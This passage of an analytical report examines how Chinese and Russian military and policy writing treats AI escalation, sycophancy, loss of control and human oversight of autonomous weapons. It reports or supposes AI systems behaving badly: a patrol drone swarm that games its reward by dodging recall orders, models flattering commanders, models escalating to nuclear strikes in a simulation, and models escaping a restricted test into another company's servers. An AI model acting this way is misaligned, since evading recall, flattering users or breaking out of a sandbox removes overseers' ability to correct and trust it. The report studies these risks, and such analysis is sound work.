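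Chinese writers usually propose education as the remedy. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that AI cannot take responsibility for its actions, so officers must understand its limits and ask it suitable questions. An author in the *PLA Daily* compares AI to a violin and says that "what really matters is the skill of the player". Others propose standard courses, libraries of practice cases, and displays that adapt to the user.

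Education improves understanding, but it does not give anyone more time. The PLA has also long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, some of whom struggle to assess a situation or make operational decisions on their own. Such officers are unlikely to overrule an AI recommendation presented with confidence, which casts doubt on the newspaper's frequent assurances that the commander always decides. Some of its own contributors even expect AI eventually to dominate battlefield decisions, from planning through to combat.

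According to the South China Morning Post, a *PLA Daily* article warns of AI sycophancy and blames it on the way developers train models, including the use of human feedback. People tend to give higher ratings to answers they like, so a model can learn to confirm what its user already believes. In a headquarters, it could endorse the plan a commander had already chosen and leave out the alternatives.

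Sycophancy is a mild form of misalignment. It occurs without any malfunction when developers want accurate advice but training rewards agreeable advice. The article goes further than the Pentagon's directive or China's diplomatic papers by naming the behaviour and tracing it to training. The problem is similar in the swarm, since a model that learns to please its raters and a drone that learns to miss recalls both score well through behaviour nobody wanted. The surveys do not report any PLA author extending the argument from bad advice to a weapon that avoids correction.

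### From a faster war to one that nobody controls

The argument that AI could escalate a conflict is the most developed part of this literature. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reconstructs it from more than 50 Chinese academic articles. On this argument, AI speeds up military operations, and armed forces may respond by handing decisions to machines. The machines are complex and hard to explain, so their behaviour is difficult to predict and each side is more likely to misjudge what the other is doing. People may then lose control of autonomous systems whose actions escalate the conflict further. Some authors think such systems could push the combatants toward "infinite escalation".

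Competition makes each of these steps more likely. Some authors fear that countries racing to field AI will deploy it before testing it properly, and that malfunctions will then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation". Others expect automated attacks and defences in cyberspace to spread into wider fighting. The last step in the argument is that a conventional clash becomes more likely to turn nuclear. Almost every article Bresnick reviewed that discussed AI and escalation concluded that AI would make escalation harder to control. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology write that large-scale military AI will increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability" of crises.

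This contradicts older Chinese thinking, in which a crisis is partly an opportunity. According to official PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation can help achieve political objectives. Chinese strategists write about "war situation control", the skill of steering a conflict toward a chosen end, and many have been optimistic that planning and technology would make it possible. In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Cunningham and Fravel describe Chinese strategists' related confidence that a conventional war need not become nuclear. Beijing's behaviour has been consistent with such confidence. It did not answer the US defense secretary's calls during the 2023 balloon incident, which makes more sense if it expected to benefit from the tension.

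Measured escalation depends on forces stopping where their leaders want them to. Suppose Beijing sends the swarm toward the foreign frigate to apply pressure, planning to withdraw it after an hour. If the frigate fires and the drones fire back, the escalation is no longer measured, and leaders on both sides must respond to an attack that neither ordered. The journal argument that AI weakens the older theory here is correct. It also identifies a mechanism specific to AI, which China's official warnings about escalation do not.

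The older theory may survive anyway. Bresnick sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its approach to crises, and stresses that none of these articles is authoritative guidance. A government that likes to apply pressure might welcome some unpredictability because it frightens the other side. The Chinese writers generally still favour building the weapons, which they see as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

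Some of the concern about stability is about weapons that work as intended. The Chinese writers covered by CSET's 2020 survey were particularly afraid of American weapons of this kind. One example was the AGM-158C, an anti-ship missile that uses AI, which they thought could help overwhelm Chinese defences or leave China less time to respond to an attack. Such a missile can destabilise a crisis while remaining under its operators' control. Counting articles that mention AI and instability will therefore overestimate how many are about machines escaping control.

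Wang and colleagues found few discussions of escalation in the later literature. The choice of journals probably explains much of this, but the subject may also have become more sensitive after 2022, or moved into internal journals. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the PLA may leave such questions to civilian researchers. Takagi found *PLA Daily* articles warning that military operations could outpace political leaders and cause an unintended war, so the concern had not disappeared from the military press by 2023. In 2024 Shi Haiming and colleagues, also of the National University of Defense Technology, warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention by a "hegemonic" country, presumably the United States.

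### A machine the Party cannot discipline

Politics gives China's leaders a further reason to distrust AI in command. According to SWP, the demand for loyalty to the Party dominates Chinese defence policy. The Party can indoctrinate, promote or prosecute a general, but it cannot control a neural network in these ways. If nobody can explain why a model recommends an attack, the Party cannot be sure that the recommendation serves its interests. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) lists political risk among the main obstacles to AI-enabled command, along with bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data.

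The Party's methods of control also take time. Political commissars share command with military officers, and Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in China, told The Washington Times (2025) that this arrangement "may hinder rapid AI decision making". He presents this as a weakness, but shared command could also be a safeguard because a second person can object. However, a commissar who has only ninety seconds will probably notice no more than the officer does.

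But Xi Jinping has shown that he distrusts his officers too. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim notes that this left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022. AI might appeal to such a leader because an algorithm has no patrons or ambitions of its own. CSET's researchers argue that China's leaders may use AI to compensate for an officer corps they regard as "weak and inexperienced", and Nouwens thinks they could use it to bypass disloyal commanders.

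Lim doubts that this would work, because some of the software would depend on the same officers. A system that recommends operations may draw on reports about readiness, training and supplies. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate in those reports, and the software would process the exaggerations as accurate data. At the end of 2025, the commission issued discipline rules that warn against "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently knows that officers falsify reports. Lim adds that systems fed mainly by sensors are much less exposed to this problem, because sensor readings don't depend on what officers choose to report.

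Replacing officers with software might give Xi a command system that never deliberately disobeys him, but it would also leave fewer people who could notice a mistake and tell him about it. Nouwens expects AI-enabled command to raise the risk of escalation, because it would be unclear how the PLA made its decisions and which data it used.

The argument that the Party's need for control makes the PLA cautious about AI comes mostly from foreign analysts, and Chinese military writers rarely make it. Lim found that the *PLA Daily* defends human command in operational terms well over twenty times as often as in terms of Party control. Wang and colleagues found no article specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, and suggest that the PLA may assume its systems will be reliable. Censorship could explain why Chinese writers rarely discuss the subject, and Lim points out that operational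 language can serve political ends. Still, the evidence for the argument comes mainly from the structure of the Chinese system, and only slightly from what its officers write.

### How much the articles reveal about the PLA

Some authors stand to gain from the problems they describe. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association writes that Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones, then asks for an industrial policy that would fund companies like those he represents. Engineers who describe poor data or missing standards often propose to fix these problems themselves. CSET found in 2020 that authors frequently cited the American lead in AI to justify more Chinese investment, and that they tended to overestimate the lead. Such complaints may still be true, but they are better evidence of what an author's institute wants to work on than of what generals fear.

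The escalation warnings are harder to explain as bids for funding, since the risk of starting a war is a poor argument for a weapons budget. Their weakness as evidence is that many of them are about the United States. Five of Bresnick's twenty reasons for distrusting AI rely at least partly on a single article by Zeng Zilin about how the American military is adopting it. Criticising American AI may, however, be a safe way to criticise Chinese AI. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treats recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. This is reasonable, but some of those recommendations may be ordinary research proposals.

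Most of the authors are also not close to military command. Of the 59 articles, 20 came from people affiliated with the PLA or its academies, 16 from the defence industry and 12 from civilian universities. Bresnick does not claim that they influence the PLA, and notes that even the officers among them may not know about its latest systems or be free to discuss them.

Fedasiuk and Bresnick reached similar conclusions about escalation, but they worked at the same centre with similar kinds of articles. Takagi's agreement counts for more because it comes from a different country and a more authoritative publication. CSET and RAND agree about data and about officers' limited grasp of AI, across almost a decade of articles. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people around the PLA know AI can fail, mislead its users and escalate a crisis.

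Zeng's survey is the main reason not to conclude that Chinese defence writers want to slow down. Zeng found that Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that AI could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few others urged caution. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who is much more widely read, wrote of the AI race that "once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up". Takagi reports that some *PLA Daily* authors expect present problems to lose their meaning once AI has changed the nature of war, as London's horse manure stopped mattering when cars arrived. The analogy is a poor one for loss of control, because that problem is likely to get worse as AI improves.

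Officials sometimes repeat these warnings. Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said that leaving life-and-death judgments to algorithms could lead to loss of technological control, according to MLex. The PLA's procurement is a better guide to how much weight such warnings carry. The requests for proposals that CSET examined from 2023 and 2024 show the PLA seeking AI for every domain of war, including systems to support commanders' decisions. Some of those requests may well include the testing and explainability requirements recommended in the journals, but the PLA was seeking AI for its commanders within two years of the articles that questioned whether it could be trusted.

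## A PLA newspaper article on AGI and war

On 21 January 2025 the *PLA Daily* published a full-page article, "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. In one paragraph, Rong and Hu ask whether people could still supervise artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it surpassed them, but they leave the question open. The question does not appear in the Pentagon's weapons directive or in China's diplomatic papers on military AI.

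### How much authority the article has

Most of the newspaper's readers are serving soldiers and members of the People's Armed Police, although the public has had access to it since 1987. Because its editors vet every article, publication shows that the PLA was willing to let its soldiers read the argument. Publication doesn't commit the PLA to the argument, and the article isn't an order.

The article ran on page 7, in a column on intelligentized warfare that had reached more than 70 instalments by April 2023. It appeared under Xi Jinping's slogan "Study Military Affairs, Study War, Study Fighting". Editors also put this slogan above routine pieces, such as China Military Online's *智能化手段重塑指挥节点击破逻辑*, a 2026 article on knocking out command posts, so it doesn't by itself indicate endorsement from the top.

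Hu's reputation is better evidence of the article's weight. Hu held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and received a merit citation on Xi's personal order. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. Both authors work at the college that teaches joint operations, so their views probably reach future commanders. But Hu has also warned that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, so the article is hardly a plea to slow down.

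Few people outside China noticed the article. A newsletter mentioned it in March 2025, and a partial translation with errors appeared in January 2026. A full English version came out later that year. The translator produced it with AI assistance, edited it, and included the original Chinese for several terms whose translation affects the argument.

### What AGI would do to war

The first of these terms is AGI. The Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include ordinary commercial software. Rong and Hu write it out once and then use the English abbreviation, which suggests that they mean the more ambitious idea. An editor's note supports this reading by describing AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. But they later blur the distinction by calling large language models a representative form of AGI, so it is often unclear whether they are warning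 about future machines or ones the PLA could buy today.

Rong and Hu start by rejecting the view that AI merely "enables" (赋能), meaning that it improves existing weapons without changing war. The Chinese term is common in economic policy, where it describes how digital technology upgrades an industry. They think AGI would do more than improve existing weapons, because it would react faster than people, know more, and speed up scientific progress. It would also make autonomous weapons better at attacking and harder to defend against.

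The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will. Some scholars hope that AGI will make war rarer by correcting such misjudgements. Rong and Hu accept that it would correct many of them, but they expect its opacity and unpredictability to create a new "artificial intelligence fog". They also describe a 理性难题 (literally "rationality problem"), by which they mean that the people using AGI may become overconfident because its predictions are so good, and then take desperate gambles.

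The article also describes how AGI could lead to war even if it remains under human control. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, and each side knows the other has the same incentive. Rong and Hu add that the technology will spread easily and that some states will probably field immature AGI weapons because they lag behind technically.

Rong and Hu describe a dilemma about deterrence. Letting AGI fire weapons entrusts human lives to a machine, but a state that refuses to do so loses much of the technology's power to frighten an enemy. They don't choose between the two. They correctly describe an experiment in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" in a simulated crisis, even from a neutral posture, but they credit it to Cornell University, which only hosts the website where the paper appeared. The researchers were at Stanford, Georgia Tech,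 Northeastern and the Hoover Institution. Press reports often made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu may have relied on those.

Following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Rong and Hu suggest that AI able to shape what people believe would not need killer robots, because it could get humans to pull the trigger. This is an extreme form of the erosion of human control. An officer whom the software had persuaded could approve a strike even with ample time to judge it, unlike the naval officer who has to approve one every ninety seconds. However, Rong and Hu mostly apply the idea to propaganda. They fear that people with malicious intent will use AGI to control a country's will to fight.

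### Machines more intelligent than their commanders

In their discussion of deterrence, Rong and Hu quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They add that some research teams doubt whether people could supervise superintelligent AI, and they ask whether "we" can truly control it. This is what AI researchers mean by loss of control, and it doesn't depend on a coding error or an enemy hacker.

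Rong and Hu's explanation is incomplete, because superior intelligence alone gives a machine no reason to resist. A system far more intelligent than any admiral might carry out every order if it had the right goals. Rong and Hu don't discuss how training gives a system its goals, or how those goals can end up wrong. The patrol swarm that learned to hide behind an island is much less intelligent than the officers who command it, yet it avoids their recall orders. Someone who learned about loss of control from this article alone would watch for a superintelligence and overlook the risk from drones like these.

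Other passages are about unreliability. Immature weapons could fail because their makers rushed them, and better engineering would help. The article also says that AI will always have some bias because humans train it, and concludes that AI can never be wholly free of human oversight.

The article comes closest to discussing misalignment when it says that AI must be "aligned" with human values. The quotation marks are in the original Chinese and seem to mark a borrowed term. But the article doesn't explain how alignment fails or how anyone would check it. Its reason for keeping AI under human control is that people might misuse it in a moment of passion. The translator rightly finds this logic strange, since the risk of misuse is a better reason to restrain people than to keep them in control of AI.

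Part of the oddity comes from translating 人性 as "human nature", which in English suggests instinct or temper. Rong and Hu define it as something determined by culture, history, behaviour and values, so "moral judgement" is nearer to what they mean. They believe that AI cannot fully copy it and that commanders therefore cannot outsource ethical and political decisions.

The nuclear experiment could have led Rong and Hu to discuss misalignment, because the models acted aggressively though nobody had told them to and the software had not malfunctioned. Rong and Hu use the result only to ask who should have the authority to fire, and don't ask why the models behaved that way.

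### What the authors want the PLA to do

The article ends by advising readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, to study it, and to strengthen oversight. It gives first priority to learning to cooperate with AGI and to guarding against an adversary's AGI 突袭. The translator rendered 突袭, a military term for a sudden attack, as "surprise strike". A plain "surprise" would have sounded like a warning about a rival's unexpected breakthrough. Read correctly, the article advises soldiers to attend first to the danger from an enemy's AGI, not from their own.

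Rong and Hu partly meet the three-part test for acknowledging a risk. They name loss of control, though only as a question, and give part of a cause, the gap in intelligence. Their call for alignment goes beyond keeping humans in charge, but they propose no test, limit or shutdown mechanism for an engineer to implement. The US Congress has at least told a committee to study how people could override AGI.

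### Later articles on AI out of control

The translator concludes that people in PLA institutions were already treating AGI as a "profoundly abnormal technology" in January 2025, and that it seems wrong to assume China's top leaders have no strategic thinking on it. The first conclusion is sound if "people" means these two authors and the editors who passed their text. The second goes too far, because a professor's essay is weak evidence of what the Central Military Commission believes. Its use of arguments from Hinton, Harari and Blainey is good evidence that PLA academics follow the international debate. Chinese policy documents rarely refer to AGI, and the government's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets targets for widespread adoption of AI (70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030), not for building human-level machines.

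The translator also found that the article had no visible follow-up, because PLA writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. RAND similarly found little about uncontrolled AI in articles up to July 2025. This pattern is weaker in the second half of 2026.

In August 2026 the *PLA Daily* published *把握军事智能体建设规律* (Kong, Chen and Sun, 2026), an article on military AI agents, which identify targets, assess situations and plan actions by themselves. Kong, Chen and Sun put loss of control (失控) first among the risks. They say that the more autonomous an agent is, the less predictable it becomes and the more likely it is to stray from its intended 目标. This word can mean "target" or "goal", so they could be describing an agent that hits the wrong ship or one that is close to misaligned. In the next sentence they warn that errors of judgement and runaway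 behaviour could set off a catastrophic chain reaction, which fits both readings.

Kong and colleagues propose more than Rong and Hu did. They want developers to consider safety at every stage, from algorithms to hardware, and to install several "safety valves" and emergency mechanisms. They don't specify that the software must be unable to interfere with the valves.

The article also lists the capacity to evolve as one of three defining features of a military agent, and looks forward to agents that keep improving their own algorithms in combat. The army's newspaper is recommending "evolution", which the foreign ministry counts among the five features of an unacceptable weapon.

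In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November article, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) likewise want combat systems to learn during a war. They expect people to move from approving each step to supervising, and perhaps eventually out of the loop altogether. Their safeguards are the most concrete in these articles. A system would have to pass stability tests before entering service, people would review decisions at set points, and control would revert to a human whenever the system's confidence was low. The last safeguard would return control to a human if a drone could not tell a winch from a missile launcher, but it would not do so for the swarm, which has high confidence about where the radio fails.

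The article uses 失控 in one place for the arms race running out of control and in another for the technology doing so. Translating it as "loss of control" in both places would overstate the article's concern about machines disobeying humans.

"Alignment" is just as unreliable a search term. Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *管窥智能化作战管理内在机理*, call for "cognitive alignment" (认知对齐) among combat units. By this they mean giving every unit the same tactical knowledge and rules of engagement before a battle, so that units which lose contact still reach the same judgements. This doesn't ensure that those judgements match what the commander wants. If the shared knowledge or rules contained a mistake, all the units would act on it while out of radio contact.

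Of these contributors, Sun and Li (2026) come closest to describing a machine that pursues the wrong objective. In *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, they warn that units acting autonomously without enough rules might blindly pursue destruction and violate the rules of engagement, or even cross political red lines. Engineers could plausibly reward destruction too much because it is easy to measure. But "units" could include human crews, and Sun and Li attribute the danger to a lack of rules, not to training. They want commanders to be the last "gate" and to take back authority at once if a system's instructions conflict with the plan.

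Xi probably influenced most of this later writing more than Rong and Hu did. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* that Xi told an AI conference on 17 July that measures against loss of control must keep up with the technology, and that AI must always remain under human control. In September, Xie (2026) wrote in the *PLA Daily* article *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Xie works at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, but the article previews a diplomatic forum and is mainly a call for international rules.

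Xi's speech did not oblige every military writer to discuss loss of control, so Kong and colleagues had some choice when they put it first. Wen and Yang (2026) discuss the speech in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, published in the *PLA Daily* twelve days later, and call AI safety ultimately a technical problem. They list algorithmic discrimination, poisoned data and deepfakes as threats, but not loss of control.

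Warnings about weapons that escape control are thus fairly normal for the newspaper, which was already printing them in 2023. Rong and Hu's article is unusual because it considers machines more intelligent than the people in charge of them, a possibility that none of these 2026 articles discusses. By contrast, the idea of an "artificial intelligence fog" has persisted. *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) similarly argues that AI leaves uncertainty in every link of the chain of command and makes that uncertainty harder to see.

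Civilian publications under the Party explain misalignment much more clearly. On the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, described how two OpenAI models broke out of a restricted cybersecurity test in July and entered the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to look for material about the test. Zhong wrote that the models had no malice and were pursuing a single goal too narrowly. In November, Guangming Daily's *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) went further and warned that models may feign compliance when they have information about their training or monitoring, and that models that habitually exploit rewards can come to exploit supervision itself. The swarm behaves in almost exactly this way. Censorship therefore does not explain well why the *PLA Daily* articles lack any such account, unless military writers face stricter rules.

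## What Russian policy and military writing say about controlling AI

In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia told other governments that people must keep control of autonomous weapons, however advanced these become. In a June 2026 position paper, it told them that "reliability, explainability and traceability" were inappropriate concepts for UN talks on military AI. The two statements can be reconciled because Russia regards human control as something each state defines for itself and objects mainly to other states setting the standard. It is hard to find out what standard Russia sets for its own forces.

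### The 2022 Concept and the national strategy

The Russian armed forces' Concept on developing and using weapons with AI is the nearest Russian counterpart to the American weapons directive. The defence ministry adopted it on 26 July 2022, and it became public at the United Nations in March 2023, according to CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). Russia probably released it through a working paper that the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists among the documents for that year's expert talks.

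Analysts describe the Concept in different ways. CNAS calls it a roadmap for adopting AI. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes it as internal guidelines on human accountability. Bendett's *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023) says it enshrines human control over "many aspects" of military AI, which may not mean all of them. The Russian government has added little. Its 2025 submission devotes one sentence to the Concept, in a passage about training soldiers in the law of war.

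The Concept's existence, date and general commitment to human control are well established, but its details are not. None of these accounts describes how the armed forces test an AI weapon, who approves it, or who withdraws one that misbehaves. Such rules may be in other documents. CNAS notes that the ministry's main programme for military robots, which it launched in 2014 to run through 2025, is classified. Detailed safeguards would fit more naturally there than in a text that Russia shows to foreign diplomats, so their absence from the open record is weak evidence that they don't exist.

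In August 2022 Colonel E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, complained in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff, that Russia had no special rules for AI weapons. He thought the law regulated their use "extremely weakly", especially in texts open to the public. He also pointed out that neither Russian nor international law requires a person to take part when a robot kills. The article appears in English in CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022). Glukhov probably finished it before the ministry adopted the Concept, which may have addressed some of his complaints. But he wanted law that the state could enforce, and nothing in the descriptions of the Concept suggests that it is legally enforceable.

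President Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in October 2019. It runs to 2030 and says little about defence. Mako writes that it applies the same principles of human accountability to military and civilian AI, but Glukhov found that its plans for legislation mainly concerned civil law, such as who owns an AI product and who pays when it causes harm. Glukhov's account seems more reliable because it is more detailed and because a military lawyer looking for rules on weapons would probably have noticed any.

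One part of the strategy is relevant to control, its definition of AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions, including "self-learning" and finding solutions without a preset algorithm. Glukhov concluded from this definition that Russian law already recognizes that a program may change after delivery, without anyone's involvement, until it differs from the one its makers supplied. The strategy promised the necessary legal conditions by 2024 and a flexible system of regulation, including guarantees of public safety, by 2030.

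Russia's defense ministry opened an AI department in September 2022, and by August 2024 the government had created a separate budget line for military AI without disclosing the amount, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024).

### Eight means of control

Russia's 2024 submission on autonomous weapons lists eight means of human control. Russia repeated the list in 2025 for all weapons with AI, and again with small changes in June 2026. The right-hand column of the table shows when each one would take effect.

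| Means of control that Russia accepts | When people exercise it |
|---|---|
| Greater reliability and fault tolerance | During design |
| Limits on types of target | During design or mission planning |
| Limits on duration, area and scale of use | During mission planning |
| Timely intervention and deactivation | During the mission |
| Testing in a real operating environment | Before and during service |
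| Allowing only people who have mastered the procedures to operate the system | Before the mission |
| Control over the production of parts and of the whole product | During manufacture |
| Control over disposal of parts and of the whole product | After service |

Only one of the eight measures necessarily involves a person acting while the weapon is in use. That can be reasonable, because limits on time and area can hold even when nobody is watching. For example, a timer could shut off the patrol swarm's engines. But Russia would let each state choose among the eight, so a state could choose only careful manufacture and well-trained crews and still claim to control a weapon that nobody can call back.

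Russia partly closes this gap elsewhere in its 2024 and 2025 submissions, where it says that the control system "should provide for intervention" to change how the weapon operates, up to complete deactivation. Russia's June 2026 paper omits this passage and mentions deactivation only as one possible method. Russia has probably not dropped the idea, because the same paper refers readers to the 2025 submission for its principles.

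The passage also allows either a human operator or "the upper-level control system" to intervene. The latter could be a headquarters staffed by officers or another program. The American directive defines an operator as a person, which rules out a program in that role for American weapons. A supervising program might well be useful, since it could track forty drones at once and detect that they lose radio contact whenever a recall is due. But it would not help if its engineers had trained it on the same faulty score as the drones.

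Russia's list of measures for reducing risk includes a stricter measure: an operator continuously monitors the weapon and can end its mission in an emergency. Russia says only that this "could be effective". The same list recommends giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions. This keeps AI from firing weapons, but it also uses AI where human control erodes most easily. The naval officer who has ninety seconds to judge each proposed attack gets the proposals from this kind of software.

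### Who decides what control means

Russia has rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" since at least 2019, arguing that it has no basis in law and would politicise the talks. The United States also dislikes the phrase. In 2025 Russia extended its objection to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Yet its own list of controls begins with greater reliability, and in 2021 it recommended limiting a weapon's tasks and targets because doing so could make the weapon more predictable.

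Russia seems to accept these qualities as goals for its engineers but not as tests that foreigners could apply. In its June 2026 paper, it asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI is "responsible", and by what criteria. The question is fair because Western governments have often drafted such standards among themselves first. Russia adds that the standards would leave the leading countries free to act while holding back everyone else. This fear is understandable, since CNAS expects Russia to lag behind the United States and China in AI in the near to medium term. But a country that is behind could also gain from limits on the leaders.

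The objection is still bad for safety, because engineers must be able to trace a machine's behaviour to its causes to tell whether a swarm misses recalls on purpose or because of bad reception. Russia may privately ask its own developers for this, but it publicly calls such categories subjective and opposes discussing them, even where their stated purpose is "to prevent unintended consequences and malfunctions".

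### The official who assigns the mission

Russia holds that responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with the official who gives it a task and orders its use. That official must understand how the weapon works, decide whether using it is advisable, and plan how to use it. States, developers and manufacturers are answerable for their decisions to create such weapons.

The Russian Federation's 2026 paper takes the view that law binds people, not machines. Someone must therefore answer for what a weapon does after launch. Even when no operator took part in the final decision to fire, someone chose to send the weapon out. Russia holds that person responsible, which prevents a commander from blaming the computer but doesn't require anyone to supervise each attack. Mako therefore interprets Russia's position as allowing commanders to maintain oversight by planning the mission and keeping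 the authority to abort it.

Glukhov identifies a weakness in this scheme. He argues that if a system rewrites its own program, the developer cannot be responsible for what it becomes, and the operator cannot fully control it because he does not know its rules of behaviour. For example, the official who sends out the patrol swarm might understand everything in the manual and still not know that the swarm has learned to hide behind an island. Glukhov adds that Russian law did not define when soldiers are criminally liable for harm caused by military robots, and that the constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences at the time.

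Mako is more confident that accountability holds, because Russian criminal law punishes breaches of humanitarian law. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be held accountable this way, but it is less clear that a commander can be if the machine carries out a lawful order unlawfully. The penalty comes after the attack, so it can make officials more careful about what they launch but cannot stop a weapon already in the air.

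### The case that existing law suffices

Russia opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, a moratorium, and even negotiations on rules of conduct. It first points out that international humanitarian law already covers every weapon. The law forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks whether a soldier or a program picks the target. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check whether new weapons are legal. Russia says it has a national system for these checks, and stresses that the article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish the results.

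Russia argues that restrictions on autonomous weapons would be premature. It described talks about them as "speculative discussions divorced from reality", partly because none were in operation (Russian Federation, 2018). Seven years later, it told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that there were still no working models (Russian Federation, 2025).

The claim depends heavily on how Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2024 it defined one as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any involvement of an operator. A loitering munition, which circles an area and then crashes into a target, is arguably ordnance, so it could fall outside the definition even if it chose the target by itself. So could any machine that an operator helps to direct at some stage. China's definition exempts most real weapons by requiring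 five features at once, and Russia's shorter definition comes close to doing the same.

Russia also argues that autonomy makes war more lawful, because software does not tire or panic and may aim more accurately, so it could reduce accidental attacks on civilians. In a 2019 paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, Russia suggested using highly automated systems to destroy military targets, protect nuclear power stations and dams, and eliminate terrorist groups. Oddly, Russia said in 2024 that autonomous weapons are commonly known to outperform human operators, then said a year later that no working model exists. It also counts an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that machines could reduce, although such attitudes lead some soldiers to refuse to commit crimes, even if they can lead others to commit them.

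The legal argument is strongest for unintended engagements. Humanitarian law requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian, which is hard to do with a weapon that nobody can stop. This rule offers much less protection against the other dangers. A swarm that did not respond to a recall but attacked only warships would not violate it, and the clash with the foreign frigate could begin without either side violating it, since both navies' machines would be firing at military targets.

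The June 2026 paper gives little sign of which dangers Russia has in mind. It says that its means of control can reduce the risks set out in three paragraphs of a report by the UN Secretary-General, but it cites those paragraphs by number without describing the risks. It says much more about AI's advantages, which have their own section.

### Officers on machines that change themselves

The closest known Russian discussion of misalignment is in an April 2021 article in *Military Thought* by V. M. Burenok, a retired major general. The article ends with a warning about systems that plan their own behaviour and change their own algorithms. Burenok wrote that allowing this puts the designer and all of humanity on "a very risky path" whose consequences nobody yet fully understands. Fink (2021) reviews the article in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* and explains that it deserves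 attention because of Burenok's background. Burenok heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, once ran the defence ministry institute that studies future weapons, and led early research on a deterrence concept that later became part of Russian doctrine.

Burenok thought the danger came from a machine's freedom to alter itself, much as China does with "evolution". He did not explain why the alterations would go wrong. He also did not want to give up the ability, since his list of unsolved problems includes how to make intelligent systems learn while they operate. Earlier that year, V. B. Zarudnitskiy, the head of the General Staff Academy, had called for self-learning AI in everything from intelligence to strategic decisions.

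Glukhov extended Burenok's point. He wrote that the operator of an AI robot sets only the final goal, while the machine works out the steps and could independently decide on illegal actions. This is half of the problem, since a machine with a sensible goal may reach it by steps that nobody would have approved. But Glukhov assumed that the machine's goal would be the one the operator gave it. The engineers who rewarded the patrol swarm for hours without intruders made the same assumption.

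His remedies are more specific than anything in Russia's UN papers. He wanted the law to list the weapons that must never have AI and the decisions that only a person may make. He also wanted it to specify when a machine must stop attacking, for example when enemy soldiers raise a white flag. He agreed with Elon Musk that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and argued for regulating it before something went wrong. He nonetheless concluded that the winner of the race for AI may gain an undeniable military advantage, provided the state runs the race lawfully.

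Glukhov names a danger, explains part of its cause and proposes legal remedies, but as a colonel writing in a journal he cannot require anyone to adopt them. Neither he nor Burenok describes a machine that behaves well in tests but differently in use, or one that learns to avoid being switched off.

### Commanders and their software

Russian defence officials regularly say that the final decision belongs to the human commander. Bendett finds that this principle guides research for now but may not always do so. Military writers expect people's role to shift gradually toward monitoring the decisions robotic systems make. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's equivalent of DARPA, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they act faster and more accurately.

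Glukhov wrote that an officer who simply presses whatever button the AI recommends plays the part of Pavlov's dog, "only with a weapon". He offered an unusual and practical solution, proposing that the law set out when an operator may reject the machine's advice without being punished. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has an obvious mistake on her record, while one who approves a bad recommendation can say that she followed the system. Legal protection would make refusal easier, but it would not give her more than ninety seconds, and Glukhov conceded that any delay can lead to defeat.

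Some defence ministry researchers have a different doubt about AI: that it lacks imagination. They argue that a neural network trained on experts' knowledge and official manuals cannot go beyond its examples, and so will miss the risky, resourceful solutions that a good commander finds under pressure. This is a sensible objection to software that copies experts, but a poor reason to expect AI to stay predictable. Systems that learn by trial and error are not confined to human examples, and can find solutions that no manual contains, such as flying behind an island to miss a recall order.

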